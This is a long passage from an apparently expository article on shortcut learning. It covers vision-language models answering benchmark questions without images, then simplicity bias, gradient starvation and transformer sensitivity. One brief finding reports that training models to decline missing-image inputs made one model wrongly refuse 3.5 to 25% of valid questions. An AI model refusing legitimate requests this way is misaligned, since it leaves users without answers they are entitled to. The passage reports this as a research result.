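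I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

where H measures uncertainty about the answer. The difference is the information that the image adds once the question is known, and it is small if the question nearly gives the answer away. The training data also contain no examples with a missing image and a refusal as the correct response.

When Ahmed and colleagues added such examples, together with examples showing the wrong image, 15 trained versions of ten models learned to decline. Before the training, they answered 45 to 88% of these inputs as if the right image were there. Afterward, they did so for 3 to 18%. On MMStar, accuracy with the correct images stayed within one point of the original. So a model can learn to decline these inputs with little change in its accuracy on valid ones. But the training sometimes made models too cautious, and in four training runs, one model wrongly declined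 3.5 to 25% of questions with valid images.

Asadi and colleagues also tested four models on six standard benchmarks. Without images, the models kept 70 to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. This ratio is easy to misread because it includes lucky guesses. For example, they used only the yes-or-no questions from VQA-RAD, a benchmark about medical scans. A coin toss would get 50% of these right, which is 71% of the accuracy of a model that normally scores 70%. On MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% correctly without the images and 61.5% with them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Guessing would score 20%, and after subtracting that from both scores, GPT-5.1 kept 57%.

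### Why guessing does worse

Asadi's team then tested whether telling GPT-5.1 that the image was missing changed its accuracy. In mirage mode, the model received the usual instructions, which refer to an image, without the image. In guess mode, the team also told it that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess with a reason. Accuracy was lower in guess mode on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, mirage mode did better in 23 subjects and guess mode in 5, with 2 ties. The team infers that the model works in two different ways, and that in mirage mode it can exploit hidden patterns in the benchmarks that it doesn't use when told to guess.

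Some benchmarks certainly contain such patterns. Asadi's team trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On unseen questions from the same benchmark, it outperformed much larger models that were given the images, and it beat radiologists by over 10% on average. The underlying language model came out months before the benchmark, so memorized test questions are unlikely to explain the result. But this model learned the patterns from those 100,000 questions, so its success doesn't show that GPT-5.1 has learned similar patterns, or that it uses them only in mirage mode.

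Memorization is a more plausible explanation for GPT-5.1, because the benchmarks are public. The prompts in both modes also named the benchmark. In a separate comparison, naming it raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on two benchmarks, possibly because the name helped the model recall either general patterns or particular questions. Since both modes included the name, memorization explains the difference between them only if the extra sentence in guess mode interfered with recall. Repeating the comparison on unpublished questions in the same format would help, because the model could still use patterns in the format but could not have memorized the answers.

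GPT-5.1 may also have become more cautious after learning that the image was missing, and each refusal loses the chance of a lucky guess. Models differ greatly in how often they refuse. In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning across several views of a scene, Gemma 4 31B refused to answer 293 of 300 spatial questions without images but only 21 of 700 counting questions. Three other models never refused. The instructions to GPT-5.1 required exactly one answer, which makes outright refusals less likely. Counting refusals in both modes would show whether it refused more often without the image.

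The wording of the guess-mode prompt may also have affected accuracy. In *Tinted Frames*, Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that models pay less attention to an image when a question is multiple-choice or yes-or-no than when it is open-ended, even when the visual reasoning required is the same. Those models had the images, so the case is different, but the result shows that phrasing can change how a model handles the same task. The guess-mode prompt combined three changes: a notice that the image was missing, an instruction to guess and a request for a reason. Testing each change separately would show which one lowered accuracy.

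Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't identified the mechanism, but their practical warning holds under any of these explanations. To find questions that don't need an image, benchmark designers often tell a model to guess. This may miss questions that the same model would answer correctly without the image under the normal prompt.

### What a partial-input score can show

A partial-input score well above chance shows that a model can answer some of the questions without the withheld part. If the model answers those questions correctly when given the full input, that is poor evidence that it used that part. The questions may still be well written. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) points out that a model that has seen the test data before doesn't need the withheld input, though another model may still need it.

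A low score doesn't prove that a benchmark is free of shortcuts, either. Before training, the text-only model in Brown's study scored about the same on MMStar (24.2) as on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5). After training on the other questions, it gained 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

Individual questions are harder to judge because of lucky guesses. Asadi and colleagues clean a benchmark by removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three models, this removed 77% of MicroVQA. If each model had guessed independently and at random among five options, the procedure would still have removed about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³).

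For a model, the score shows how it responds when part of the input is missing, including whether it detects that it is missing. The gap between this score and normal accuracy also gives a minimum for how often the missing part changes the answer. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA was 17.7 points higher with the images, so apart from random variation, the images must have changed its answer on at least 17.7% of the questions, and they may have contributed to many more. Asadi and colleagues describe the accuracy without images as the larger, "non-visual component" of performance. This assumes that a model that can answer from the text alone still does so when it has the image.

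*Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the colour of a pavement, whose text and options strongly suggest "grey" even without a picture. Two imaginary models show why the blind test isn't enough to prove a shortcut.

| Input | Model that ignores pictures | Model that uses pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | Grey | Grey |
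| Question and a picture of a grey pavement | Grey | Grey |
| Question and a picture of a red pavement | Grey | Red |

The models give the same answer without a picture as they do with a picture of the expected grey pavement. Their answers differ only when the pavement is red. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) face this problem in *Mirage Probes*, where they label answers for a study of models' internal activations. They label an answer given with the image "mirage-like" if the model gives the same answer in similar words without it. The second model's answer about the grey pavement could get that label even though the model used the picture. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that the label is only a proxy.

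To find out whether a model uses an image, researchers therefore have to change the image and keep the question. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) did this in *Seeing without Looking* with POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a particular object appears in a photograph. Without the photographs, all seven models they tested fell to near chance, so the models' normal scores depended on the photographs. Lan and colleagues then took photographs that contained the object and used an image generator to replace it with something unrelated. The correct answer was now always "no", but the six models in this test still answered "yes" between 27% (Qwen3-VL-4B) and 63% (LLaVA-1.5-7B) of the time. The rest of the scene probably suggested the missing object, as a baseball field suggests a glove. The models often failed to use the part of the photograph that the question was about, which removing the whole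 photograph could not have revealed.

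## Why does training settle on easy cues when better evidence is available?

When a model reports a glove that isn't there in a photograph of a baseball field, it is probably relying on the field, even though the photograph shows no glove. Regularities in the data explain why such a cue usually works, but not why a network relies on it when the same picture contains better evidence.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of a feature. *Predictivity* is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data, and *availability* is how easily a network can extract it from the input. In a picture of a gull on a beach, the bird's shape may be the more predictive feature, but the sand and sea fill most of the frame and may be more available.

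### Trading reliability for ease

Hermann and colleagues built artificial datasets in which they could set the two properties independently. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, z_c for the core feature and z_s for the shortcut. Each number indicates the label by its sign, so its predictivity is

ρ = Pr(y = sign(z))

To make an input, they multiply each number by an amplification factor α, place it along its own random direction w in a 100-dimensional space, and add the results:

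x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

Increasing α_s makes the shortcut more available but leaves its predictivity unchanged.

Even the statistically optimal classifier may make some use of the shortcut. The researchers therefore measure how much more closely a classifier's decisions follow the shortcut than the core feature, call this its reliance, and compare the network with the optimum:

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

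When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks over-relied on the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied mainly on it even when it was less predictive than the core feature. Linear networks were relatively unbiased, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias. The bias appeared with both ReLU units, which pass on positive values and set negative ones to zero, and tanh units, which squeeze values into the range −1 to 1. Adding more layers made the bias larger.

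Hermann and colleagues also analysed very wide two-layer networks mathematically. Let a be a feature's amplification and μ the average distance of its values from zero in the direction of the label, so that a larger μ means higher predictivity. In a linear network, amplification produces no bias. In a ReLU network, the difference between the reliance on feature 1 and on feature 2 has the same sign as

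a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²

The feature with the larger product of a and μ therefore has more influence. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04, so the less reliable feature would have more influence if its amplification were more than about 1.24 times as large. The derivation relies on several approximations, and the two features differ only from the ninth derivative of the measure onwards, so the result is more reliable for the direction of the bias than for its size.

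Hermann and colleagues found the same trade-off in images. They drew a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label, and a ResNet-18 relied too much on the larger shape even when it was less predictive. They then trained the network to recognize birds in Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background often matches the type of bird. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on mismatched pictures fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Accuracy recovered when the researchers enlarged the birds, removed patches of the background or removed its colour. These changes made the background less available without changing how often it matched the bird.

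### Simple features and starved gradients

Amplifying a feature makes it stronger but not simpler. Hermann and colleagues also varied how deeply a feature was hidden by passing it through random nonlinear layers before adding it to the input. Hiding the core feature more deeply than the shortcut also increased the shortcut bias. This second kind of availability is close to an older idea, simplicity bias.

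*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a classifier needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. A linear feature needs one piece, with one class on each side. A "5-slab" feature needs several because the classes alternate across five bands. The researchers trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on data with one linear feature and several 5-slab features. They then scrambled some features in the test data and measured the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

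Scrambling the linear feature reduced the AUC to 0.5, which is chance. Scrambling all the 5-slab features left the AUC at 1.0, so the networks ignored them. Adding more complex features made no difference. But the linear feature was enough for a perfect score, so training on this data didn't penalize the networks for using it alone. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, add that the early evidence came from partly artificial datasets because the field had no general definition of a feature. They propose a definition for networks with a single hidden layer and establish that these networks have the bias.

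Simplicity bias describes which feature a network learns. Gradient starvation is a possible reason why it doesn't go on to learn the others. Classifiers usually learn by minimizing −log p, where p is the probability they give to the correct label. An example's influence on the next update is then proportional to 1 − p:

| Probability given to the correct label | Influence on the next update |
|---|---|
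| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 |

Once an easy feature has raised the predicted probability of the correct label to 0.99, the example has a fiftieth of the influence on training that it had at 0.50. Any better evidence in the same example then has little effect on the weights.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for what happens when one feature appears in every example of a class and another appears in only some. Learning the frequent feature reduces the gradient that the rarer one needs. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows the effect with points on a plane and a network of 500 hidden units. When no straight line separates the classes, the network learns a boundary that uses both axes. If the points are shifted slightly so that a straight line can separate the classes, the network uses only the horizontal axis.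 Longer training, several standard regularizers, a different optimizer and a different architecture all failed to produce a curved boundary in this second case.

### Common words

Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, looked for similar effects in language models of the BERT generation. They ranked the words in a training set by their local mutual information with each label:

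LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log(p(y | w) / p(y))

The logarithm is large if word w makes label y more likely than usual, and the factor p(w, y) gives more weight to pairs that occur often. The top 5% of words include negations, numbers, punctuation and function words. In 25.3% of the MNLI (MultiNLI) training examples, the word with the most influence on BERT's prediction came from this top 5%, and in 66.0% at least one of the three most influential words did. In FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the shares were 10.8% and 31.44%.

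These shares would be easier to interpret alongside the figure for a randomly chosen word, because function words and punctuation make up much of any sentence. The importance scores are also approximate, because Du and colleagues computed them from BERT's output vectors, which already mix information from neighbouring words.

Du and colleagues found clearer evidence using an artificial shortcut. They put a rare quotation mark in front of the hypothesis in 10% of the entailment examples and trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the modified data. When they added the mark to every test example, the model always answered "entailment", although its accuracy without the mark was 81.96%.

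Du and colleagues also report that models learn shortcut examples first. They gave each MNLI example a shortcut score, then trained BERT on the higher-scoring half of the examples, followed by the lower-scoring half. Validation accuracy rose quickly during the first stage and fell during the second. However, the score partly measures how closely the model's use of words after one pass through the data resembles its final use, so learning an example early raises its score by definition.

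If overconfidence on shortcut examples causes the problem, softening the training labels for those examples should help. When Du and colleagues did this, BERT's accuracy on HANS, which tests for reliance on word overlap, rose from 52.17% to 58.03%. But it also rose to 55.28% when they assigned the shortcut scores at random, so more than half of the gain didn't depend on identifying the right examples.

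### A proof for a small network

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow the whole process mathematically in a setting where the core feature and the shortcut have exact definitions. An input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label depends only on the first two and is positive when they differ, a rule known as exclusive-or or XOR:

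y = −x₁x₂

The third number is the shortcut. It equals the label except in a fraction λ of the examples, which form the minority group. All the other numbers are noise.

| x₁ | x₂ | Label | Usual value of x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Neither x₁ nor x₂ is informative about the label by itself, so a network has to combine them. But x₃ is informative on its own, which Gardner and colleagues' definition of a competency problem rules out.

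The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. LaBonte and Muthukumar train it by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a small batch of examples. Every batch is new, so more training also means more data. Learning goes through three phases:

1. **Alignment.** Each neuron has an input weight for x₃ and an output weight. Within a very short time, the two have the same sign in every neuron, so that a positive x₃ pushes the output towards the positive label.
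2. **Rapid growth.** The weight on x₃ now grows exponentially. The XOR weights grow at a similar proportional rate but get a much smaller initial push, by a factor of about √d. For inputs with 10,000 numbers, that is a factor of 100. By the end of this phase, the network's predictions depend almost entirely on x₃.
3. **Suppression.** The network is now confident and correct on the majority group, so those examples have little influence on the updates. The weight on x₃ grows more slowly but doesn't shrink, while the growth of the XOR weights becomes exponentially small.

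The main theorem describes the result after T training steps. For a sufficiently large constant C, with probability at least 1 − d^(−C),

accuracy on the majority group ≥ 1 − d^(−C)

accuracy on the minority group ≤ d^(−C)

As d grows, majority accuracy tends to 1 and minority accuracy to 0. This happens even when the network has about as much data as it would need to learn XOR without a shortcut. The theorem doesn't cover training beyond that point.

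It also requires a nearly perfect shortcut, with λ much smaller than 1/log d. The share of exceptions must therefore shrink to zero as the inputs get longer. The reason lies in the third phase, where the change in the shortcut weight w at each step is approximately proportional to

w(1 − λ − q)

Here q is the network's typical confidence when it follows x₃. The shortcut weight stops growing when q reaches 1 − λ, the rate at which the shortcut is right. If λ stays at 0.1, growth stops at a confidence of 0.9. Beyond that point the shortcut weight shrinks, which weakens the suppression and allows the XOR weights to grow.

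In simulations with 100 input numbers and ten neurons, the network learned XOR when λ was large enough. Several neurons learned it around step 500. Some neurons specialized in XOR, while others continued to respond to the shortcut, x₃.

LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse an idealized single neuron. Once the shortcut has stopped growing, the XOR signal grows exponentially at the rate

R = 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ)

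The table applies their formulas to three values of λ, with an XOR signal that starts at 0.01. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

| Share of exceptions (λ) | Growth rate of the XOR signal (R) | Time until it overtakes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.396 | 12.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.091 | 59 |
| 0.001 | 0.014 | 404 |

In this simplified case, rarer exceptions delay learning the better rule but don't prevent it. This hasn't been proved for a whole network, so the evidence that networks eventually learn the better rule is preliminary.

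Real data may be less favourable to learning the intended rule than the model suggests. In McCoy's experiments, BERT learned to rely on word overlap even though about 11% of the relevant training pairs were exceptions, and a crude rule about negation could handle half of those. In the XOR data, no such crude rule works for the minority group, so the network can reduce its remaining errors only by learning the intended rule.

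### The price of a rule in bits

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the effect of more data by treating learning as compression. Suppose someone has to send a list of labels to a colleague who already has the inputs. The sender can first describe a rule for predicting the labels and then send only what the rule leaves uncertain. A label to which the rule gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a label predicted with probability 0.5 costs one bit and a certain one costs nothing. Some of this cost may be unavoidable because the labels are partly random. Leaving that part out gives

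total cost = bits for the model + N × excess bits per example

where N is the number of training examples. The hypothesis is that a trained network uses whichever rule has the lowest total.

Suppose a model could learn any of three rules, with description lengths and losses invented for illustration. A shortcut takes few bits to describe but is often wrong. A robust rule takes more bits and makes fewer errors. An environment-specific rule identifies where each example came from and uses whatever is typical of that place, as the pneumonia detector did when it recognized the hospital. This rule takes many bits to describe but has no excess loss on the training distribution.

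| Training examples (N) | Shortcut: 100 + 0.30N | Robust rule: 1,000 + 0.05N | Environment-specific rule: 10,000 + 0N | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 1,050 | 10,000 | Shortcut |
| 3,600 | 1,180 | 1,180 | 10,000 | Shortcut and robust rule tie |
| 50,000 | 15,100 | 3,500 | 10,000 | Robust rule |
| 180,000 | 54,100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Robust and environment-specific rules tie |
| 1,000,000 | 300,100 | 51,000 | 10,000 | Environment-specific rule |

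The robust rule takes 900 more bits to describe than the shortcut but encodes each example in 0.25 fewer bits, so its total description becomes shorter after 900/0.25 = 3,600 examples. The environment-specific rule takes another 9,000 bits to describe and saves a further 0.05 bits per example, so it needs 180,000 examples to make up the difference. More data therefore favors the robust rule over the shortcut at first, and later favors an overly complex rule that may fail in a new hospital.

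This is compatible with Gardner and colleagues' warning that more data from a biased process leaves the bias unchanged. The share of exceptions stays the same, but the total number of bits needed to encode them grows with N. If there were no exceptions, the shortcut would need 100 bits for any N, and no amount of data would make the robust rule need fewer bits than the shortcut. The XOR theorem concerns cases close to this one.

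To test the account, Marty and colleagues trained networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. Besides the digit's shape, each image had a colour, which was an easy but unreliable clue, and a watermark drawn from a set of patterns specific to the image's environment. A network had to memorize the patterns to use the watermarks, so a larger set made the watermark rule more complex.

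The researchers estimated how many bits each rule required by training separate networks on data in which only one of the three features was informative. They calculated the bits for the model from the extra prediction errors a network made before it had seen enough examples to learn the rule. They then trained new networks on the complete images, with different values of N, and shuffled one feature at a time to see which one the predictions depended on most.

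Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points were close in value and had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched to the digit earlier when colour was less reliable, and switched away from it later when the set of watermarks was larger. They switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt change. Marty and colleagues attribute this to mixed rules that use two features at once, which their calculation leaves out.

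This is strong agreement for one artificial task, but the measure of complexity depends on the networks themselves, because a rule counts as simple if the same kind of network learns it from few examples. The experiment therefore shows that how quickly a network learns each feature on its own predicts which one it will rely on when they compete. It doesn't explain why some features are easier to learn. The theory also implies that pretraining could let a model learn a robust rule from less data, because a pretrained model already has some of the information the rule needs. Marty and colleagues suggest this but don't test it.

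### How much depends on the optimizer?

*The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares two optimizers, SGD and Adam, on several datasets with spurious features. An optimizer turns gradients into changes to the weights, and Adam adapts the step size for each weight. Adam gave significantly better worst-group accuracy, meaning accuracy on the type of example a model handles worst. In these datasets, that is usually the type for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The paper concludes that Adam's solutions use a richer set of features.

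*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) complicates this picture with Muon, a newer optimizer used to train models such as DeepSeek-V4. Muon treats the update to each layer as a matrix, which can be broken down into separate directions, each with a strength called a singular value. If the ordinary update is USVᵀ, where S holds the strengths, Muon applies approximately UVᵀ, which gives every direction the same strength.

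In a simple linear network, ordinary gradient descent learns the strongest pattern in the data first, then the weaker ones one by one. A simplified version of Muon learns them all at the same speed. We might expect a network trained this way to rely less on shortcuts, since it doesn't learn the strongest pattern before the others.

Dragutinović and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with one extra bright pixel, whose position revealed the digit. The model trained with SGD relied almost entirely on the digit's shape for much of its training, while the model trained with Muon began to use the pixel earlier. To see which feature each model relied on more, they moved the pixel to the position for a different digit. The SGD model then predicted the digit that matched the shape more often, while the Muon model predicted the digit that matched the pixel more often.

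The result depended on the pixel's brightness. When the pixel was faint in training, SGD reached higher accuracy on digits without it, and when it was bright, Muon did. A person would probably call the pixel the simpler feature in both cases, but its strength also affected what the network learned, as amplification did in Hermann's experiments. SGD tends to learn the strongest feature first, which helps when that feature is the intended one and hurts when it is the shortcut. The comparison used each model's highest accuracy at any point in training, so a developer would need shortcut-free test data to know when to stop.

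Learning one pattern at a time can also help a network find shared structure. In another test, Dragutinović and colleagues gave a linear network seven input formats and seven output formats for the same simple task, but trained it on only 14 of the 49 combinations. When trained with SGD, the network also solved the combinations it had not seen, but with the simplified Muon it did poorly on them despite fitting the training combinations perfectly.

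### The architecture before training

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, examined networks before any training, so that the optimizer could have no effect. They gave each network random weights, computed its output on a regular grid of inputs, and measured how rapidly the output varied across the grid. (For text, a comparable measure of complexity is sensitivity, which counts the single positions whose change would alter the output.)

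Almost all the random ReLU networks computed simple, slowly varying functions, regardless of their depth or weight size. With tanh, Gaussian or sine units, the functions became much more complex as depth or weight size increased. Two common components of modern networks limited complexity. Residual connections, which let a signal bypass a layer, kept it low, and layer normalization, which rescales the internal values, stopped it from rising with weight size. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention layers do, increased complexity. The number of neurons per layer made no difference.

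These tendencies affected what the networks learned when the data contained a shortcut. Teney and colleagues trained small networks to predict a value that matched both a handwritten digit and a band of colour next to it. They multiplied the input to each layer's nonlinear units by a constant, which raised the initial complexity of the networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine units. With a small constant, the networks learned the colour more easily. Accuracy on the digit was highest with a medium constant and fell again with a larger one. Changing the architecture can therefore reduce a network's reliance on a shortcut even if the data and training method stay the same, but only if the new architecture is biased towards a level of complexity that suits the intended rule.

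The architecture mattered more than the starting weights. When Teney and colleagues began training from a complex function in a network whose design favours simple ones, the network still didn't end up with a complex solution. They don't claim that the optimizer is irrelevant, and they leave open how its influence interacts with the architecture's. An architecture that favours simple functions makes them common among the possible settings of the weights, and the optimizer affects which of those settings training reaches.

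Most of their networks were small, but they found a similar pattern when they gave GPT-2, a 2019 language model, random weights. With its standard activation function, it generated fairly repetitive, compressible sequences. Switching to ReLU made the sequences simpler, while tanh or sine made them more complex. This shows that a transformer has a bias towards simple sequences before training, but it doesn't show that the bias determines which shortcuts a fully trained language model learns.

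## Is the learned decision function too simple or too complex?

If a network learns a simple rule that uses only a few words, deleting the other words can't change its answer. That would account for many of the short fragments described earlier. But Feng and colleagues explained their fragments differently. Their models were highly confident about meaningless inputs, and the importance of each word could change abruptly after a harmless deletion, which suggests an irregular function rather than a simple one. The first explanation concerns how easily the label changes, while the second concerns how confidence behaves on inputs unlike the training data.

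### Counting the positions that change the label

Researchers usually define sensitivity for functions of binary strings, in which every position is 0 or 1. The sensitivity of a function f at a string x is the number of positions where flipping the bit changes the output:

s(f, x) = number of positions i for which f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped)

For strings of length n, average sensitivity is the mean over all 2ⁿ strings:

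as(f) = (1/2ⁿ) Σₓ s(f, x)

A rule that copies the first bit of a ten-bit string has a sensitivity of 1 at every string, because only flipping that bit changes the output. The parity rule, which outputs whether the number of ones is even, has a sensitivity of 10 at every string, because flipping any bit changes the output.

| Rule for ten bits | Positions it depends on | Average sensitivity | Strings with sensitivity 0 |
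|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the first bit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Parity of two bits | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Parity of all ten bits | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Majority (more ones than zeros) | 10 | 2.46 | 562 |
| All ten bits are ones | 10 | 0.02 | 1,013 |

LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof uses the exclusive-or rule, which is the parity of two bits. The competing shortcut copies a single bit and is less sensitive than exclusive-or.

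A rule can depend on every position and still have low sensitivity. The all-ones rule depends on every bit, yet its average sensitivity is far below that of the rule that copies one bit. The string of ten ones has a sensitivity of 10, the ten strings with a single zero have a sensitivity of 1 each, and all other strings have a sensitivity of 0. The average is therefore 20/1,024, or about 0.02. Majority also depends on every bit, but one flip changes its output only when the ones and zeros are almost balanced.

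A rule that depends on k positions has an average sensitivity of at most k. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) also cites a theorem that any function with low average sensitivity can be approximated by a rule that depends on few positions. For example, a rule that always outputs 0 depends on no positions and disagrees with the all-ones rule on only one of the 1,024 ten-bit strings, but that is the only string the all-ones rule was meant to detect.

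A text has sensitivity 0 if no single substitution changes its label. Leave-one-out tests, which remove one word at a time, would probably show little effect on such a text, even if the model used every word.

### Transformers prefer insensitive functions

Bhattamishra and colleagues compared small transformers, the architecture behind current language models, with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a running memory. They first tested networks with random weights. When they drew the weights uniformly from a wide range, most of the transformers computed functions of very low sensitivity, while the LSTMs computed more sensitive ones. With the smaller starting weights that developers normally use, both types of network had low sensitivity, though the transformers' was still somewhat lower.

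One comparison tested how often random models compute parity on five-bit strings. A function chosen at random from all possible functions on these strings has less than a one in two billion chance of being parity. About one in 30,000 of 10 million random LSTMs computed it, while none of 10 million random transformers did.

The researchers then trained both types on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels. There are about 1.1 trillion strings of that length, so the training data specified the function's output for only a tiny fraction of them. Both types learned more sensitive functions as training went on, but once they had fitted all 1,000 labels, the transformers' functions were consistently less sensitive than the LSTMs'. Since both fitted the same data perfectly, the difference must have come from the networks and how they learn.

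This preference can help or hurt, depending on the task. The researchers gave each type of network 30,000 training strings of 40 bits, labelled by the parity of either all 40 bits or four particular bits.

| Task | Transformers | LSTMs |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of all 40 bits | Struggled to fit the training data or generalize | Generalized easily |
| Parity of 4 of the 40 bits | Generalized well | 100% on training strings, about 50% on new ones |

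The transformers still generalized perfectly on the four-bit task when 5 to 20% of the training labels were wrong. They found the right rule, which ignores 36 of the 40 bits. Their training accuracy levelled off at the share of correct labels, so at that stage they hadn't memorized the errors.

In another experiment, the first bit of each string determined whether the label was the parity of all the bits or of only four. The LSTMs fitted all the training data but learned only the full parity rule. On new strings, they scored nearly 100% where that rule applied and 50% where the four-bit rule applied. The transformers learned only the four-bit rule, and their training accuracy stopped at about 75%, which is what a network would get by solving one half of the task and guessing on the other.

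Bhattamishra and colleagues warn that the bias towards low sensitivity doesn't directly explain why transformers do so well on these sparse tasks. Transformers and LSTMs performed similarly when the strings varied in length. The researchers also measured sensitivity on real text by replacing each word of a film review with ten random words in turn and counting how often the predicted label changed. Both types of model again learned increasingly sensitive functions, but this time the transformers didn't end up less sensitive than the LSTMs. The results on bit strings are therefore weak evidence about which words a sentiment model will neglect.

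### When noisy data favour a simpler rule

Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, describe a case where transformers learn a function that is too simple. They computed each label from a clean string, then flipped some of the string's bits at random before training on it. They then tested whether the transformers could predict the labels of clean strings.

Noise of this kind can make a simpler rule the best one for the training data. Suppose the label is 1 only when two bits are both 1, and noise flips each bit with a probability of 0.3. If both noisy bits are 1, the chance that both were originally 1 is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the best prediction for every noisy string is 0. The rule "always 0" has an average sensitivity of 0, compared with 1 for the true rule, but it misses every positive example on clean strings.

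Peters and colleagues found that this is typical of random rules that depend on a few bits. The best function for noisy strings is rarely more sensitive than the true rule and is often less sensitive. Their transformers reached nearly the best possible accuracy on noisy strings but failed on clean ones. The transformers did learn sparse parities and majorities of an odd number of bits, which are unusual because the true rule is also the best one for noisy strings. On the majority tasks, the median transformer beat the best of 300 LSTMs even at modest noise levels.

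Peters and colleagues blame both the noise and the transformers' preference for simple functions. It is hard to tell how much the preference contributes, because any learner that does as well as possible on the noisy data will miss the true rule if a simpler one predicts better. Extrapolating from bit strings, they suggest that language models trained on text with many errors may have similar trouble with tasks such as arithmetic, where one symbol can change the answer.

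### Why average sensitivity isn't enough

The transformers' preference for low sensitivity has a mathematical basis. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) proves that on long inputs a transformer can fit a sensitive function only at a sharp minimum of the loss, where small changes to the weights quickly spoil the fit. The paper cautions that this preference does not necessarily help on real data.

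*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi et al., 2026) examines how many strings have each level of sensitivity, not just the average sensitivity. A transformer's attention combines information from all N positions. If the weights are limited in size, attention can't stay concentrated on one position as the string grows, so flipping one bit has an effect of only about 1/N. Layer normalization divides internal values by their spread, so it can amplify this effect a lot only when the spread is close to zero, which is rare with random weights.

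Their main theorem follows from this. For a transformer with random weights, D values per position and L layers, the number of strings of length N with sensitivity 0 is, with probability 1, at least

N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

for every sufficiently large N. A function with fewer such strings occupies a region of zero volume in the space of possible weights. Parity is one example, because every flip changes its output. The rule that copies the first bit is another, since flipping that bit always matters. According to the theorem, transformers almost surely fail to compute this rule on sufficiently long strings, even though its average sensitivity is only 1.

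But every transformer the researchers trained on this rule learned it perfectly for strings of 100 bits. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only beyond some unspecified length. For a network with D = 256 and L = 4, which is within the range they tested, the formula gives about 10⁵⁴ strings when N is 100. Only about 10³⁰ strings of that length exist, so the guarantee can't apply to such a network at 100 bits. Kövér and colleagues acknowledge that the required length may exceed anything used in practice.

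The transformers also learned majority perfectly at 100 bits, where its average sensitivity is about 8. The theorem allows this at any length because majority has a huge number of strings with sensitivity 0. By this account, a rule that reads one fixed position is harder to learn on very long inputs than one that weighs every position, even though the first rule has a lower average sensitivity. The theorem also covers only random weights. Kövér and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to reach functions that occupy almost none of the weight space. The trained networks they measured did keep the bias, but they have no proof for trained networks.

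A transformer is likely to compute a function under which many inputs keep their label after any single change. This makes it easier to reduce an input to a fragment by deleting words one at a time without changing the prediction, but it doesn't determine which words a trained model will use or whether the model should become less confident as words disappear.

### Confidence far from the data

Feng and colleagues compare their fragments to the "rubbish examples" of image research, which are inputs that a network classifies confidently but a person would not assign to any class. They think training never taught the models to lower their confidence on such inputs. The training data contains no one-word questions whose correct answer is "can't tell".

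Overfitting late in training may contribute to the model's confidence on the fragments left by input reduction, but it is probably not the only cause. Late in training, a network can keep lowering its loss by making its predictions more extreme, even though its accuracy on new examples has stopped improving. If this fully explained the confidence, versions of the model from earlier in training should produce more sensible fragments. Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on versions of DrQA saved after every pass through the training data and got similar results from the early ones. Extra training may still have had some effect on confidence.

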